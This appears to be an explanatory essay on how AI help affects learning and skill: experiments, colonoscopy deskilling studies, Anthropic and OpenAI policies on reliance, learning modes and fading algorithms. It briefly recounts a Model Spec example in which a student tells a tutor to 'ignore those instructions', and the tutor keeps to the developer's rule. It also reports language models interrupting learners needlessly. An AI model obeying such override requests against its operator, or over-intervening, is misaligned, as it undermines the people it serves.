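Maier and colleagues tested whether people would make better choices about AI help if the options were clear to them. In August 2026, 704 British adults practised fractions with an assistant, knowing they would then sit a test alone. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it.

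With this design, access to AI did no clear harm. People with the plain assistant got 62% of the test right and people without AI got 65%. A rough interval around that gap runs from 11 points worse to five points better, so the result is consistent with the six-point loss that Liu and colleagues found with a similar task. But only 39% of the people with Maier's plain assistant ever asked for a complete answer, while 61% of Liu's AI users said they had used it mainly to get answers. The nuisance of having to ask may have put some people off.

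Some participants also received feedback after every problem. A chart showed how much of the work they and the assistant had each done. Short notes described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for on the next problem. The feedback never told them to ask for less help.

Compared with people who had the assistant without feedback, those who received feedback had about half the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and higher odds of getting a test problem right (odds ratio 1.51, 95% interval 0.98 to 2.33). Their raw scores averaged about 65%, compared with 60%. Differences in ability can't easily explain this, because the researchers assigned the feedback at random. This is some of the better evidence that taking fewer answers helps people learn, but it isn't strong, since the interval includes no effect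 and the result is significant only because Maier and colleagues had committed to a one-sided test. The people who received feedback also did no better than those without AI.

The feedback worked mostly by interrupting the habit of taking one answer after another. About as many people asked for at least one answer with it as without it, but after taking one, people took the next in 56% of cases with feedback and 70% without. An assistant could give the analyst similar feedback by mentioning, after a busy week, that it had written all eight of her joins, though she might decide that this was fine.

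Maier and colleagues also tested a scoring system in which a correct answer earned ten points if the person had worked alone or asked only for guidance, and one if they had taken the full answer. People used the assistant less, but they didn't clearly take fewer full answers, and their test scores didn't rise. Discouraging all help seems to work less well than steering people towards the useful kind.

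Leaving the choice to users creates another difficulty. In Maier's experiment, people who felt less confident about fractions asked for more answers and did worse on the test. If that holds elsewhere, the people who most need practice are the most likely to skip it.

### Experienced doctors after using AI

All these experiments concern people who are learning or practising for a test. Deskilling, the loss of a skill once held, needs a different kind of study. The best-known one, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

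*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

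Other explanations remain, because nobody assigned the AI at random. The review mentions seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. The last seems especially important, because after the AI arrived, some patients had a colonoscopy with it and some without. If doctors tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find, which would again be confounding by indication. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the centres recorded.

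A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a simpler measure than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test.

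| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Afterwards their rate was still higher than at the start, but mainly because the three doctors who had found polyps least often each did no more than 25 of the final procedures. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding polyps were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher odds after the AI than before it, so a moderate loss is possible.

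Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The Polish doctors did their unassisted procedures in the same months as they used AI for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary, lasting only while doctors are regularly using AI. Another possible reason is that the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians even when it was on, so they are unlikely to have come to depend on it.

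The less experienced doctors may be an example of never-skilling. Their final procedures came on average about 17 months after their earliest ones in the trial, and they hadn't clearly improved in that time. Perhaps they relied on the AI instead of learning to look for themselves. But trainees' detection rates may level off after a few hundred procedures anyway, and three of the seven doctors contributed little data to the final period. We can't distinguish between these explanations because the trial had no comparison group that trained over the same months without ever having the AI.

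### What happens over months

Most of the controlled evidence covers a very short time. Liu, Wu, Maier, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people in the same session as they used the AI. Contractor and Reyes waited a week, and by then the gain in test scores had shrunk from 7.2 points to 3.9. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework showed a lasting loss.

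Records of ordinary use cover longer periods but can't easily separate cause from effect. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, skill grew more slowly when their records showed stronger signs that AI was replacing practice. This didn't hold for users who had competed in two elite contests, the ICPC and the IOI. They may have used AI differently, or perhaps they would have improved anyway.

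*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examines logs from ALEKS, a learning platform, and links generative AI to less time on maths problems and less knowledge afterwards. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform, so they have unusually good data and perhaps a stake in the result.

Small losses of skill in one session could add up over a year of daily use. They could also level off if people learn which tasks to keep for themselves or get enough practice from the work they still do alone. A 15-minute experiment is too short to show which happens. Newer assistants may also have larger effects than the chatbots in these studies, because they can finish a whole piece of work from one short request. Shen and Tamkin expect people to lose more skill that way, since even writing a question to a chatbot makes someone think about the problem.

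In nearly all of these studies, the help also stopped all at once. Clinical training reduces help in steps, and so do teachers who use fading, which means giving less help as a learner improves. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* found no earlier study of whether a hint-giving tutor changes its help when a student stays stuck. These experiments have not yet tested whether people keep more skill when an assistant withdraws help gradually.

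## What assistants are now told to do

Developers have had to decide, without waiting for such tests, how much their assistants should help. Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each publish a document on how they want their models to behave. For adults, both documents start from what the person asks for, so an assistant that follows them will coach mainly when the person wants coaching. Both companies and Google also offer modes in which the assistant teaches instead of answering.

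### Reliance that a person would endorse

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's behaviour. Under it, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can simply write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on Claude isn't in their interest.

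Under this test, the sales manager gets his figures. The junior analyst gets coaching if she mentions she is trying to learn SQL. If she doesn't, she will probably get a finished query, although she needs the practice. Claude could still coach her if it inferred that she was harming her own prospects, but it would have to work that out from a few messages.

The test concerns what people want, whereas an attending who lets a resident operate has to judge what the resident can do. It also depends on people knowing what they lose by relying on an assistant. The Turkish students who practised with an ordinary chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less. An analyst in their position could think it over, sincerely endorse her reliance and still be wrong about its effects. Feedback like that in Maier's experiment would give her a better basis for deciding.

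Askell and colleagues list several things Claude should weigh in any request, including the person's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and long-term wellbeing. These can conflict, since the analyst may want a working query by five o'clock and also want to be good at her job in a year. In one of their examples, a user asks Claude to fix a bug and Claude notices others. Claude should point them out but need not fix them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should then do it the user's way.

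In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them", and to care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It also argues that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. The constitution acknowledges that Anthropic has a commercial interest too, because the company needs Claude to be helpful in order to operate. That doesn't make the other reasons wrong, but a company that sells an assistant has little to gain from customers who no longer need it.

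Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgement in Claude instead of giving it strict rules. Askell and colleagues accept that this makes Claude less predictable and harder to evaluate. On reliance, Claude therefore has no list of activities and no threshold at which coaching should stop. Its choice resembles an attending's ad hoc decision, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was correct in a particular conversation. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes.

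### OpenAI's limits on second-guessing the user

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Taken alone, this value could justify a lot of coaching, since an analyst who can write her own queries is better able to act for herself. But *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats a different value, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation.

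*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Model Spec passage most directly relevant to doing and teaching. Under this passage, GPT should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It may point out that a choice that seems harder now would better serve the user's deeper commitments. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI's reason is that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, which risks paternalism.

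Suppose the analyst said last week that she wanted to practise joins, and today she asks for a query at ten to five. GPT could remind her of this and offer to go through the query with her tomorrow. If she still wants it written, GPT should write it. The passage doesn't support refusing on the grounds that she might be grateful later.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The passage above has an example of a user who might regret sending an angry email, which seems to have the same weakness, because most people would welcome that warning. The analyst is much less certain to regret not having learned to join tables, since that depends partly on which jobs she takes later.

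The Spec also ranks instructions by authority, which determines who can turn coaching on or off. OpenAI (2025) described the ranking in the previous version, and Mowshowitz finds it fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by its instructions for particular products or groups of users, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and even hints from the context can override them. OpenAI said it put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

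OpenAI illustrated the need for such defaults with the example of a user who asks for code without saying whether they want a detailed explanation or just something that runs. In the analyst's terms, this is the choice between level 1 and a plain service. A default makes the model's response predictable, and the user or developer can change it.

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, includes a worked example about teaching. A developer has set up a maths tutor for a ninth-grader and instructed it to give hints instead of full answers. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. In the recommended reply, the tutor keeps working through the problem with the student, because the developer's instruction outranks the student's. Under the same ranking, the analyst's employer could give her an assistant that only coaches.

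In the 2025 version, OpenAI justified giving developers broad latitude by predicting that those who restricted users too much would be less competitive. Competition is a poor safeguard for teaching, because a student who dislikes a strict tutor can open another chatbot and get the answer. Good tutors may therefore lose users along with needlessly restrictive ones.

Newsroom America also reports a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. An assistant could therefore remember that the analyst wants to learn, but this wouldn't show whether she can now write a join by herself. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

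### Teenagers

OpenAI leaves less up to teenagers than to adults. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that they have different developmental needs. In August 2026 the company launched a separate version of its chatbot for them. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI automatically puts people in this version if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18.

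ChatGPT's version for teenagers puts learning ahead of instant answers, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that refuses to do your kid’s homework*. That headline goes further than OpenAI, which says the product helps teenagers learn, think critically and deepen their understanding. OpenAI has made coaching the default for teenagers, so they don't have to ask for it.

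The company decides who belongs to the group by age, which is poor evidence of skill. A 17-year-old who excels at algebra gets the same version as a 13-year-old just starting it, while a 19-year-old beginner gets the adult version. Residency programmes had much the same problem when they used time in post to judge skill. Age is a more sensible basis for the product's other protections, such as its stricter safety filters.

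Also, if teenagers simply move to the adult version at 18, they will suddenly lose the emphasis on learning, regardless of what they can do by then.

Parents get some control over how a teenager uses the chatbot. Keverenge lists quiet hours, control over settings and limited safety alerts. None of these is a judgement that the teenager is ready to do a particular kind of work alone.

### Modes that teach

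Adults who want coaching can ask for it or switch on a learning mode. The table describes three of these modes as they were at launch in 2025.

| Mode | How the user turned it on | What the assistant did first | How the user could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's study mode | Chose "Study and learn" from the tools menu | Asked questions, gave hints and checked understanding | Switched it off during the conversation |
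| Claude's learning mode | Chose the "Learning" style | Asked how the user would approach the problem | Chose another style |
| Gemini's Guided Learning | Chose "Guided Learning" when writing a request | Broke the problem into steps and asked open-ended questions | Started an ordinary chat |

All three modes hold back the finished answer, at least at first, but the user can get it by leaving the mode. When OpenAI launched study mode, parents and teachers had no way to lock a student into it. OpenAI built it by giving the existing model extra instructions. Instructions are quicker to change than a trained model, so OpenAI accepted that the mode would sometimes behave inconsistently.

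None of the three launched with a schedule for reducing help. Study mode could adjust to the user's answers and, through memory, to earlier chats. Its quizzes also gave some feedback on progress, but OpenAI said it was still exploring goal-setting and progress tracking across conversations. A student who had solved nine equations in a row might get a harder one next. That adjustment is useful, but it isn't fading, because there was no agreed point at which the hints would stop.

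Anthropic took a different approach in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. With the learning setting on, Claude writes most of the program and leaves marked gaps for the user to fill. For the analyst, it might write a whole query except for the line that joins orders to deliveries. She would then practise the part where double counting happens, while Claude wrote the parts she already knows. This works only if Claude chooses the gap well, since she would learn very little from writing the line that selects last week's dates.

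The trials of hint-giving tutors support the general design of these modes only indirectly. Google built Guided Learning on LearnLM, but human tutors supervised LearnLM in the British schools trial. The trial therefore gives little evidence about a pupil who uses Guided Learning alone at home and can leave whenever it gets tedious.

Maier's experiment, in which people could get the full answer by asking, is probably a closer match. It suggests that a mode people can easily leave may avoid much of the harm from ready answers without improving on ordinary practice. But the experiment covered only fractions in a single session, so the result may not hold over a school year or in a first job.

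More motivated people are probably more likely to turn on a learning mode, so comparing users who do with users who don't can't show whether the mode helps them learn. Developers could make a fairer comparison by turning the mode on by default for a random half of new users, letting everyone change the setting, and later testing both halves without AI.

### Where the policies fall on the scale

| Policy | What the assistant does | Nearest supervision level |
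|---|---|---|
| Either document, for an adult who just wants the result | The task | None, because it is a service (level 1 if the person studies an explanation) |
| Claude's constitution, for someone who wants to improve | Coaches | 2 |
| ChatGPT for Teens, for schoolwork | Coaches by default | 2 |
| The three learning modes | Coach until the user leaves | 2 |
| Claude Code's learning setting | Shares the work with the user | 2a |

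Nearly everything assistants are now told to do falls at level 2 or outside the scale. An analyst can move herself to level 3 or 4, but neither company has described when the assistant should conclude that she is ready and move her there.

So the policies contain something like levels, but only two, and each applies to a whole conversation or person, whereas an attending decides about one activity. The analyst may be ready to count orders alone and still need help with joins, but an assistant in learning mode would coach her through both unless it detected the difference.

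Assistants gather some weak evidence of a user's competence. Study mode asks questions to find the user's level, and an assistant with memory may recall earlier mistakes. An attending physician would use such evidence to decide what a resident may do next, whereas an assistant in a learning mode uses it to choose the next question. The user can still get the full answer, no matter how badly she is doing.

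Nor is anyone responsible for choosing the level in the way an attending is. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies and invite criticism, and an employer or school can decide which assistant people use. But if the assistant writes the analyst's joins for a year and she never learns to write them, nobody decided that she should work that way. It resulted from many small choices she made, each of which the assistant followed.

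A standing permission is missing partly because users have some authority over the assistant, whereas in residency the competence committee has authority over the resident. OpenAI's ranking of instructions lets the company, developers and users limit what the model may do. Anthropic's constitution likewise has Claude give weight to instructions from users and from the businesses that deploy it.

The analyst can use that authority to save a lasting instruction, for example that the assistant should let her attempt every join before it comments. Under either document, the assistant should generally follow this instruction in later conversations if it can see it. She could still cancel it late on a busy day, and she would have to judge for herself when she no longer needed it.

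## A rule for doing, coaching and stepping back

Designers of teaching software have long tried to let the program decide when a learner no longer needs help. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) calls this the "fading" problem and notes that human teachers face it too. Existing programs reduce their help on a schedule, in response to the learner's last attempt, or according to an estimate of the learner's skill.

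### Three kinds of fading

Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling (2006) compared withdrawing help on a fixed schedule with withdrawing it according to the student's last attempt. They taught 65 American high school students to analyse electrical circuits, using up to eight problems of three steps each. On the fixed schedule, the program solved every step of the first two problems. Students then solved the last step of the next two, the last two steps of the two after that, and all of the final two. They moved on at this pace even if they got everything wrong.

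In the other version, a student who correctly solved the steps left to her got one more step to solve in the next problem. If she made a mistake, the next problem showed that step worked out again. On an immediate test, these students averaged 95 on problems like those they had practised, compared with 87 for the fixed group, and 20 compared with 7 on less familiar problems. They also spent slightly less time practising. But Reisslein and colleagues tried only one timetable, and a slower one might have suited the weaker students better.

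Fixed withdrawal is still in use, partly because it is easy to build. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026) describes software for adults learning at work that limits the help a learner can request once she starts an independent attempt at a new task. The software doesn't estimate whether she is ready.

Reacting to the last attempt is harder in a chat, because people often don't make a clear attempt. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a Python programming tutor that divides each task into decisions, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. If the learner is stuck on a decision, the tutor asks about it, then adds a hint, then works through a smaller example of the same kind. It gives the answer last, and only for that decision. Once the learner uses the help, the tutor returns to its lightest form of help.

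In the experiment, 131 adults used this tutor, one that answered on request, and one that only asked questions unless the learner gave up. The adjusting tutor gave away the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 60% for the tutor that answered on request and 16% for the one that asked questions. Learners found the adjusting tutor less frustrating than constant questions but more frustrating than immediate answers. Hou and colleagues didn't test anyone without the tutor afterwards, so the study can't show who learned more.

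Their records do show how little evidence a tutor has when it reduces help. Only 282 of the tutor's 515 reductions followed an answer to its question. Whether a message was about the decision in hand seemed to matter more than how much it explained. After messages about that decision, the tutor later had to give away 29% of the decisions still open, compared with 40% after other messages. Learners who just said they were fine did better on this measure than those who gave a full explanation, but that may only be because they stopped engaging with the tutor, which then had fewer chances to give anything away.

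A running estimate of skill uses more than one attempt. In *Worked Examples and Tutored Problem Solving*, Salden, Aleven and colleagues (2008) tested such an estimate in a geometry tutor that tracked each theorem separately. The tutor used Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which has four parameters (*FoundationalASSIST*, 2026): the chance that the student already knew the skill, the chance of learning it at each attempt, the chance of a lucky guess, and the chance of a slip by someone who knows it.

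Suppose the tutor estimates a 50% chance that a student knows a theorem. A student who doesn't know it has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, and one who does has a 10% chance of slipping. The probability that the student knows the theorem and answers correctly is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability of a correct guess is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A right answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82%, while a wrong answer would lower it to 11%. The tutor then raises the estimate a little, because the student may have learned something from the attempt.

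Salden and colleagues had the tutor stop showing worked steps for a theorem when the estimate reached 0.7, and start again if it fell below 0.5. In a laboratory study of 57 German students, those with this tutor scored 52% on a test of new problems, while those with fixed fading and those with no worked examples both scored 41%. The gap was just as wide a week later. In an American classroom, the groups' scores didn't differ at first. Three weeks later they differed in the same direction as in the laboratory, but this result was less certain, partly because many students had missed tests.

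These results favour adjusting help to the person, but the studies are small, and each compared this with only one timetable. They also fit the expertise reversal effect, since worked steps help most before a student understands the theorem.

### Learning to Coach

None of these tutors calculates what a bit of help now will do to the learner's ability later. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built that calculation into a coach for people learning to race a simulated drone. Their method, Learning to Coach, treats coaching as a game between two players who want different things. The learner wants to fly well now and is happy to accept help. The coach's reward is how well the learner would fly if the coach left immediately and never came back, which they call the value of independence:

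value of independence = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the scores the learner would earn alone at each future moment, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later scores less weight. A coach that maximised the learner's present score would fly the drone itself.

The coach helps by mixing its own steering with the learner's:

steering = λ × expert's command + (1 − λ) × learner's command

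At λ = 1 the expert software flies, and at λ = 0 the learner does. The coach can change λ from moment to moment, so it might help a novice through a gate and then return control on the straight.

Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners using reinforcement learning, in which software improves its strategy by trial and error. These learners steer more erratically when their skill is low, and their skill can change after each success or failure. Novices gain most from successes, while skilled learners gain more from their mistakes than novices do. Calculating the value of independence takes a lot of computation, so during training the researchers rewarded the coach for raising the simulated learner's skill instead.

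The researchers prove that if one coach makes improvement more likely than another at every skill level, it will do at least as well on independence. But the proof assumes that skill never falls, so it doesn't cover deskilling. The researchers also chose how simulated learners respond to failure, so the coach's tendency to step back partly reflects their assumptions about teaching.

The coach can't measure a real person's skill directly, so it estimates skill separately for each gate from how quickly the learner gets through. After every three coached laps, the learner flies one alone, which gives a measurement unaffected by the coach's help. In the study, 33 people, mostly beginners, trained for about 40 minutes with one of three coaches. The table shows how their unaided flying changed.

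| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Coach | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Fixed fading | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Smallest correction that avoids failure | 6.2% | 1.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their coach is better than the other two. The averages support this, but with only 11 people in each group, chance could explain all the differences (P values from 0.09 to 0.16). Nobody practised entirely alone, so the study also can't show whether any of the coaches is better than ordinary practice.

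A developer could apply the same objective to the analyst's assistant by judging it on how well she writes queries without it. The developer could set aside some queries for her to write alone, like the solo laps, to measure this. The method is harder to apply because an assistant can't blend its keystrokes with hers, and nobody has a realistic simulation of how people learn to write queries.

### Proximal State Nudging

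A coach can also choose which difficulties a learner meets. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, steer learners towards situations in which help makes a large difference. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not yet alone. For every situation, the method estimates:

learnability = expected score with help − expected score without help

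The gap is small when the learner can already cope alone, or when the situation is so hard that she fails even with help. Srivastava and colleagues estimate it by comparing assisted with unassisted attempts, so they don't need a theory of how people learn. Bragg and Brunskill (2019), in *Fake It till You Make It*, pursued the same goal of giving help that also teaches, but their method relied on stronger assumptions about the learner.

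The software then considers several ways the next few moments could go and scores each one:

score = w₁ × average learnability + w₂ × task reward

The software takes the first action of the best-scoring plan, then repeats the process. Srivastava and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. The method also reduces help where there is most to learn. If the software usually has 80% of the control and learnability is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its share falls to 40%. The software might therefore guide a racing driver towards a difficult bend, then help her less once she is in it.

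The researchers tested this on 60 people in a driving simulator. Thirty raced, with two practice laps each, and 30 learned to park between two cars, with four practice attempts each. In each group, a third practised with Proximal State Nudging, a third with ordinary shared control and a third alone.

In racing, drivers who had used Proximal State Nudging improved their unaided lap time about five times as much as those who had used ordinary shared control. People who had practised alone improved their lap time even more, but they had over twice as many collisions while practising and gained less in smoothness and in how closely their driving matched an expert's. In parking, Proximal State Nudging had the clearest benefit when people started from an unfamiliar angle, where they gained more than seven times as much as with ordinary shared control. Ratios like these can be large because the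 comparison group hardly improved. Ordinary shared control kept people safest while they practised parking.

So self-practice is more dangerous but not obviously worse for learning. The analyst can practise alone without that danger, because a wrong total in a practice database harms nobody.

Using learnability is also a problem when the assistant can do the whole task. If it writes every query correctly, the gap between her score with help and without it is her failure rate when she works alone. That rate is highest for the queries she understands least, so the assistant would steer her towards hopeless problems. "With help" would have to mean with hints, so that a query she couldn't write even after a good hint would count as too hard for now.

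### An illustrative rule

Much simpler arithmetic can show what the decision depends on. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that decide when to intervene, finds that people can inspect fixed rules but that these rules fail when conditions change. Learned policies suit individuals better, but it is harder to be sure what they will do. The rule below is a fixed one that people can inspect, but it is only an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are hypothetical.

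An assistant needs a rule because it seems to judge poorly, while someone is still working, whether they need help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four language models watch a simulated student solve problems and decide whether to intervene. The models intervened in 90% of cases, usually early, and two of them interrupted nearly every student who would have succeeded alone. They recognized unnecessary help much better once they had seen the whole attempt and its result, when they chose to interrupt fewer than 3% of the successful attempts. Asking them to intervene only when truly necessary changed little, though newer models may do better.

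The rule starts from p, the chance that the analyst gets a particular kind of query right without help:

p = (unaided successes + 1) ÷ (unaided attempts + 2)

The added 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before there is any evidence. Someone with no record therefore starts at 0.5, and one lucky success moves her only to 0.67.

Only unaided attempts count. A full draft counts as unaided if the analyst writes it before the assistant comments. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a small study of statistics students, those with unrestricted AI had the highest average on the last practice exercise but not on the quiz they took without help.

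The assistant then works out the extra harm to expect if it leaves her alone instead of coaching her:

extra harm = (1 − p) × harm per uncaught error × (share of errors uncaught alone − share uncaught when coached)

The assistant steps back if this is less than the learning gained, which is how much more she learns from writing a query alone than from writing it with coaching. Let that gain be one unit and the harm from an uncaught error be 20 units. Suppose 40% of her errors go uncaught when she works alone and 10% when the assistant coaches her.

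If she got eight of her ten unaided queries right, p is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. The extra harm is 0.25 × 20 × 0.30 = 1.5 units. This is more than the one unit of learning, so the assistant coaches. The table shows how the answer changes.

| Unaided record | Harm per uncaught error | Errors uncaught alone | p | Extra harm | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 20 | 40% | 0.75 | 1.5 | Coaches |
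| 18 of 20 | 20 | 40% | 0.86 | 0.82 | Steps back |
| 8 of 10, asks when unsure | 20 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.5 | Steps back |
| 18 of 20 | 100 | 40% | 0.86 | 4.1 | Coaches |

Asking for help when unsure does more for her here than ten further queries. This is one reason supervisors trust trainees who ask.

The stakes matter at least as much. At 20 units of harm, the assistant would step back after she got five queries right in a row, but at 100 units she would need 29. An assistant that used one standard for every query would be too strict about the sales team's weekly count or too lax about a figure for the company's accounts.

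Anyone who finds the units too abstract can count errors instead. If her record is eight right in ten, leaving her alone lets through about seven or eight more errors per 100 queries than coaching her would. If it is 18 right in 20, the difference is about four. Her manager could probably judge which difference is tolerable.

These estimates are rough. Eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 94%, which puts the extra harm anywhere from 3.1 units down to less than 0.4. More unaided attempts would narrow the range, but an assistant that coaches her on every line never sees any, so it has to let her draft some whole queries alone, as Wang's coach lets the learner do some laps alone.

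The assistant can also step back while still checking her work. Suppose it leaves the writing to her, reads the finished query before anyone uses it, and misses 12% of her errors. At eight in ten, the extra harm is only 0.1 units. Stepping back to level 3 is therefore easy to justify, and the difficult decision is when to stop checking. The learning gain from stopping is also the most doubtful, because hardly any evidence shows that people learn more when nobody checks their work. If that gain is zero, the rule never justifies ending the check in her case, although the assistant might still end it to save time.

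A simulation in *When not to help* (2025) gives some support to selective help. A policy that gave no advice in familiar situations led to 91% correct decisions, compared with 85% for constant advice and 77% for no advice. But the simulation assumed that needless advice makes people pay less attention to later advice, so whether the result applies to real users depends on whether they react that way.

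### When the assistant should just do it

Coaching also has a drawback. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm deciding how much to involve a worker who is less productive than the AI. Involving the worker lowers output now but raises the worker's skill later, so only the future skill can justify it. If that skill has no value to anyone, the firm should leave the work to the AI.

The same reasoning applies to the sales manager who wants last quarter's returns. He has never written a query, so the formula puts p at 0.5, which is generous. Suppose one in 100 of the assistant's own queries contains an error that nobody catches. The expected harm is then:

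- 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 units if the assistant writes the query
- 0.5 × 0.10 × 20 = 1 unit if it coaches him
- 0.5 × 0.40 × 20 = 4 units if it leaves him to write it alone.

He places no value on learning to write queries, so nothing offsets the extra harm or the time he would spend, and the assistant should do the task. It should also do the task for the analyst with 18 successes in 20 if she placed no value on learning, because coaching her would still have an expected harm of 0.27 units.

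At eight in ten, coaching has an expected harm of 0.5 units, 0.3 more than having the assistant write the query. But learning does have value to her, so coaching is worthwhile if what she learns is worth more than 0.3 units plus the value of her time. It probably is on an ordinary morning. At ten to five, with finance waiting, her time is worth much more and she can practise the same join tomorrow, so the assistant should write the query.

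### When to bring help back

The assistant should restore help when the analyst makes a run of mistakes, faces an unfamiliar kind of query, or has gone a long time without practice. A rule that only reduced help would leave her without it after her skill had slipped.

One mistake shouldn't be enough to make the assistant resume coaching. If the analyst with 18 successes in 20 gets her next query wrong, the extra harm rises from 0.82 to 1.04 units, just over the threshold of 1, and two more successes would bring it back under. The assistant would keep switching between coaching and stepping back. Salden's tutor avoided this by using a lower threshold for restoring help than for withdrawing it. Here, the assistant could step back when the extra harm falls below 1 and resume coaching only when it passes 1.2, which would take two mistakes in a row.

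A long record creates the opposite problem. Someone with 90 successes in 100 attempts could then make five mistakes in a row and still have an extra harm of only 0.9. Counting only the latest 20 attempts would solve this, because at most 15 of them could be successes and the extra harm would be at least 1.6.

Some lapses are temporary. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose accuracy in recognising normal mammograms fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% later that morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that assigns each case to a person or a model, depending partly on how the person has done recently. With simulated people whose accuracy drifted, it did better than a system that ignored time. But it learns how the person is doing only from the cases it gives them. If the assistant takes over all the analyst's joins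 after a bad afternoon, it can't notice when she has recovered, so it should soon let her draft one again.

The way she asks for help may also give some warning. *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (2026) found that changes in how students sought help during a session gave information about later unaided performance that average use didn't. The study covered a single session with one chatbot, so a change in how she asks is a better reason to look at a few more drafts than to restore help.

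For a new kind of query, the assistant should start a new count. Salden's tutor kept a separate estimate for each theorem and Wang's coach for each gate, since skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. If the analyst combines orders with refunds for the first time, p goes back to 0.5, the extra harm is 3 units and the assistant coaches. Deciding what counts as new is difficult. She never builds a record if the assistant treats every query as new, but if it treats none as new, it won't check her first refund query because of her record with simple totals.

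Old evidence should count less after a long gap in practice. The assistant might halve the weight of past attempts for every three months without practice. After six months, 18 successes in 20 would count as 4.5 in 5, which gives a p of 0.79 and an extra harm of 1.3 units. The lower weight reflects the assistant's uncertainty about whether she still has the skill, and doesn't assume she has forgotten anything.

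Months in which the assistant wrote all her joins count as disuse, even if she worked every day. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, says the remedy for this kind of deskilling is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. So when the assistant restores help, it should coach her through the next few joins, because writing them for her would prolong the disuse.

### What nobody can measure yet

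The easiest number in the rule to estimate is p. The share of errors that go uncaught is harder because those errors aren't recorded. A senior analyst could estimate it by rechecking a random sample of finished queries, including some the assistant had approved. The harm from an error varies enormously between queries, and the assistant often doesn't know who will use the figure. A manager could at least sort queries roughly by what depends on them.

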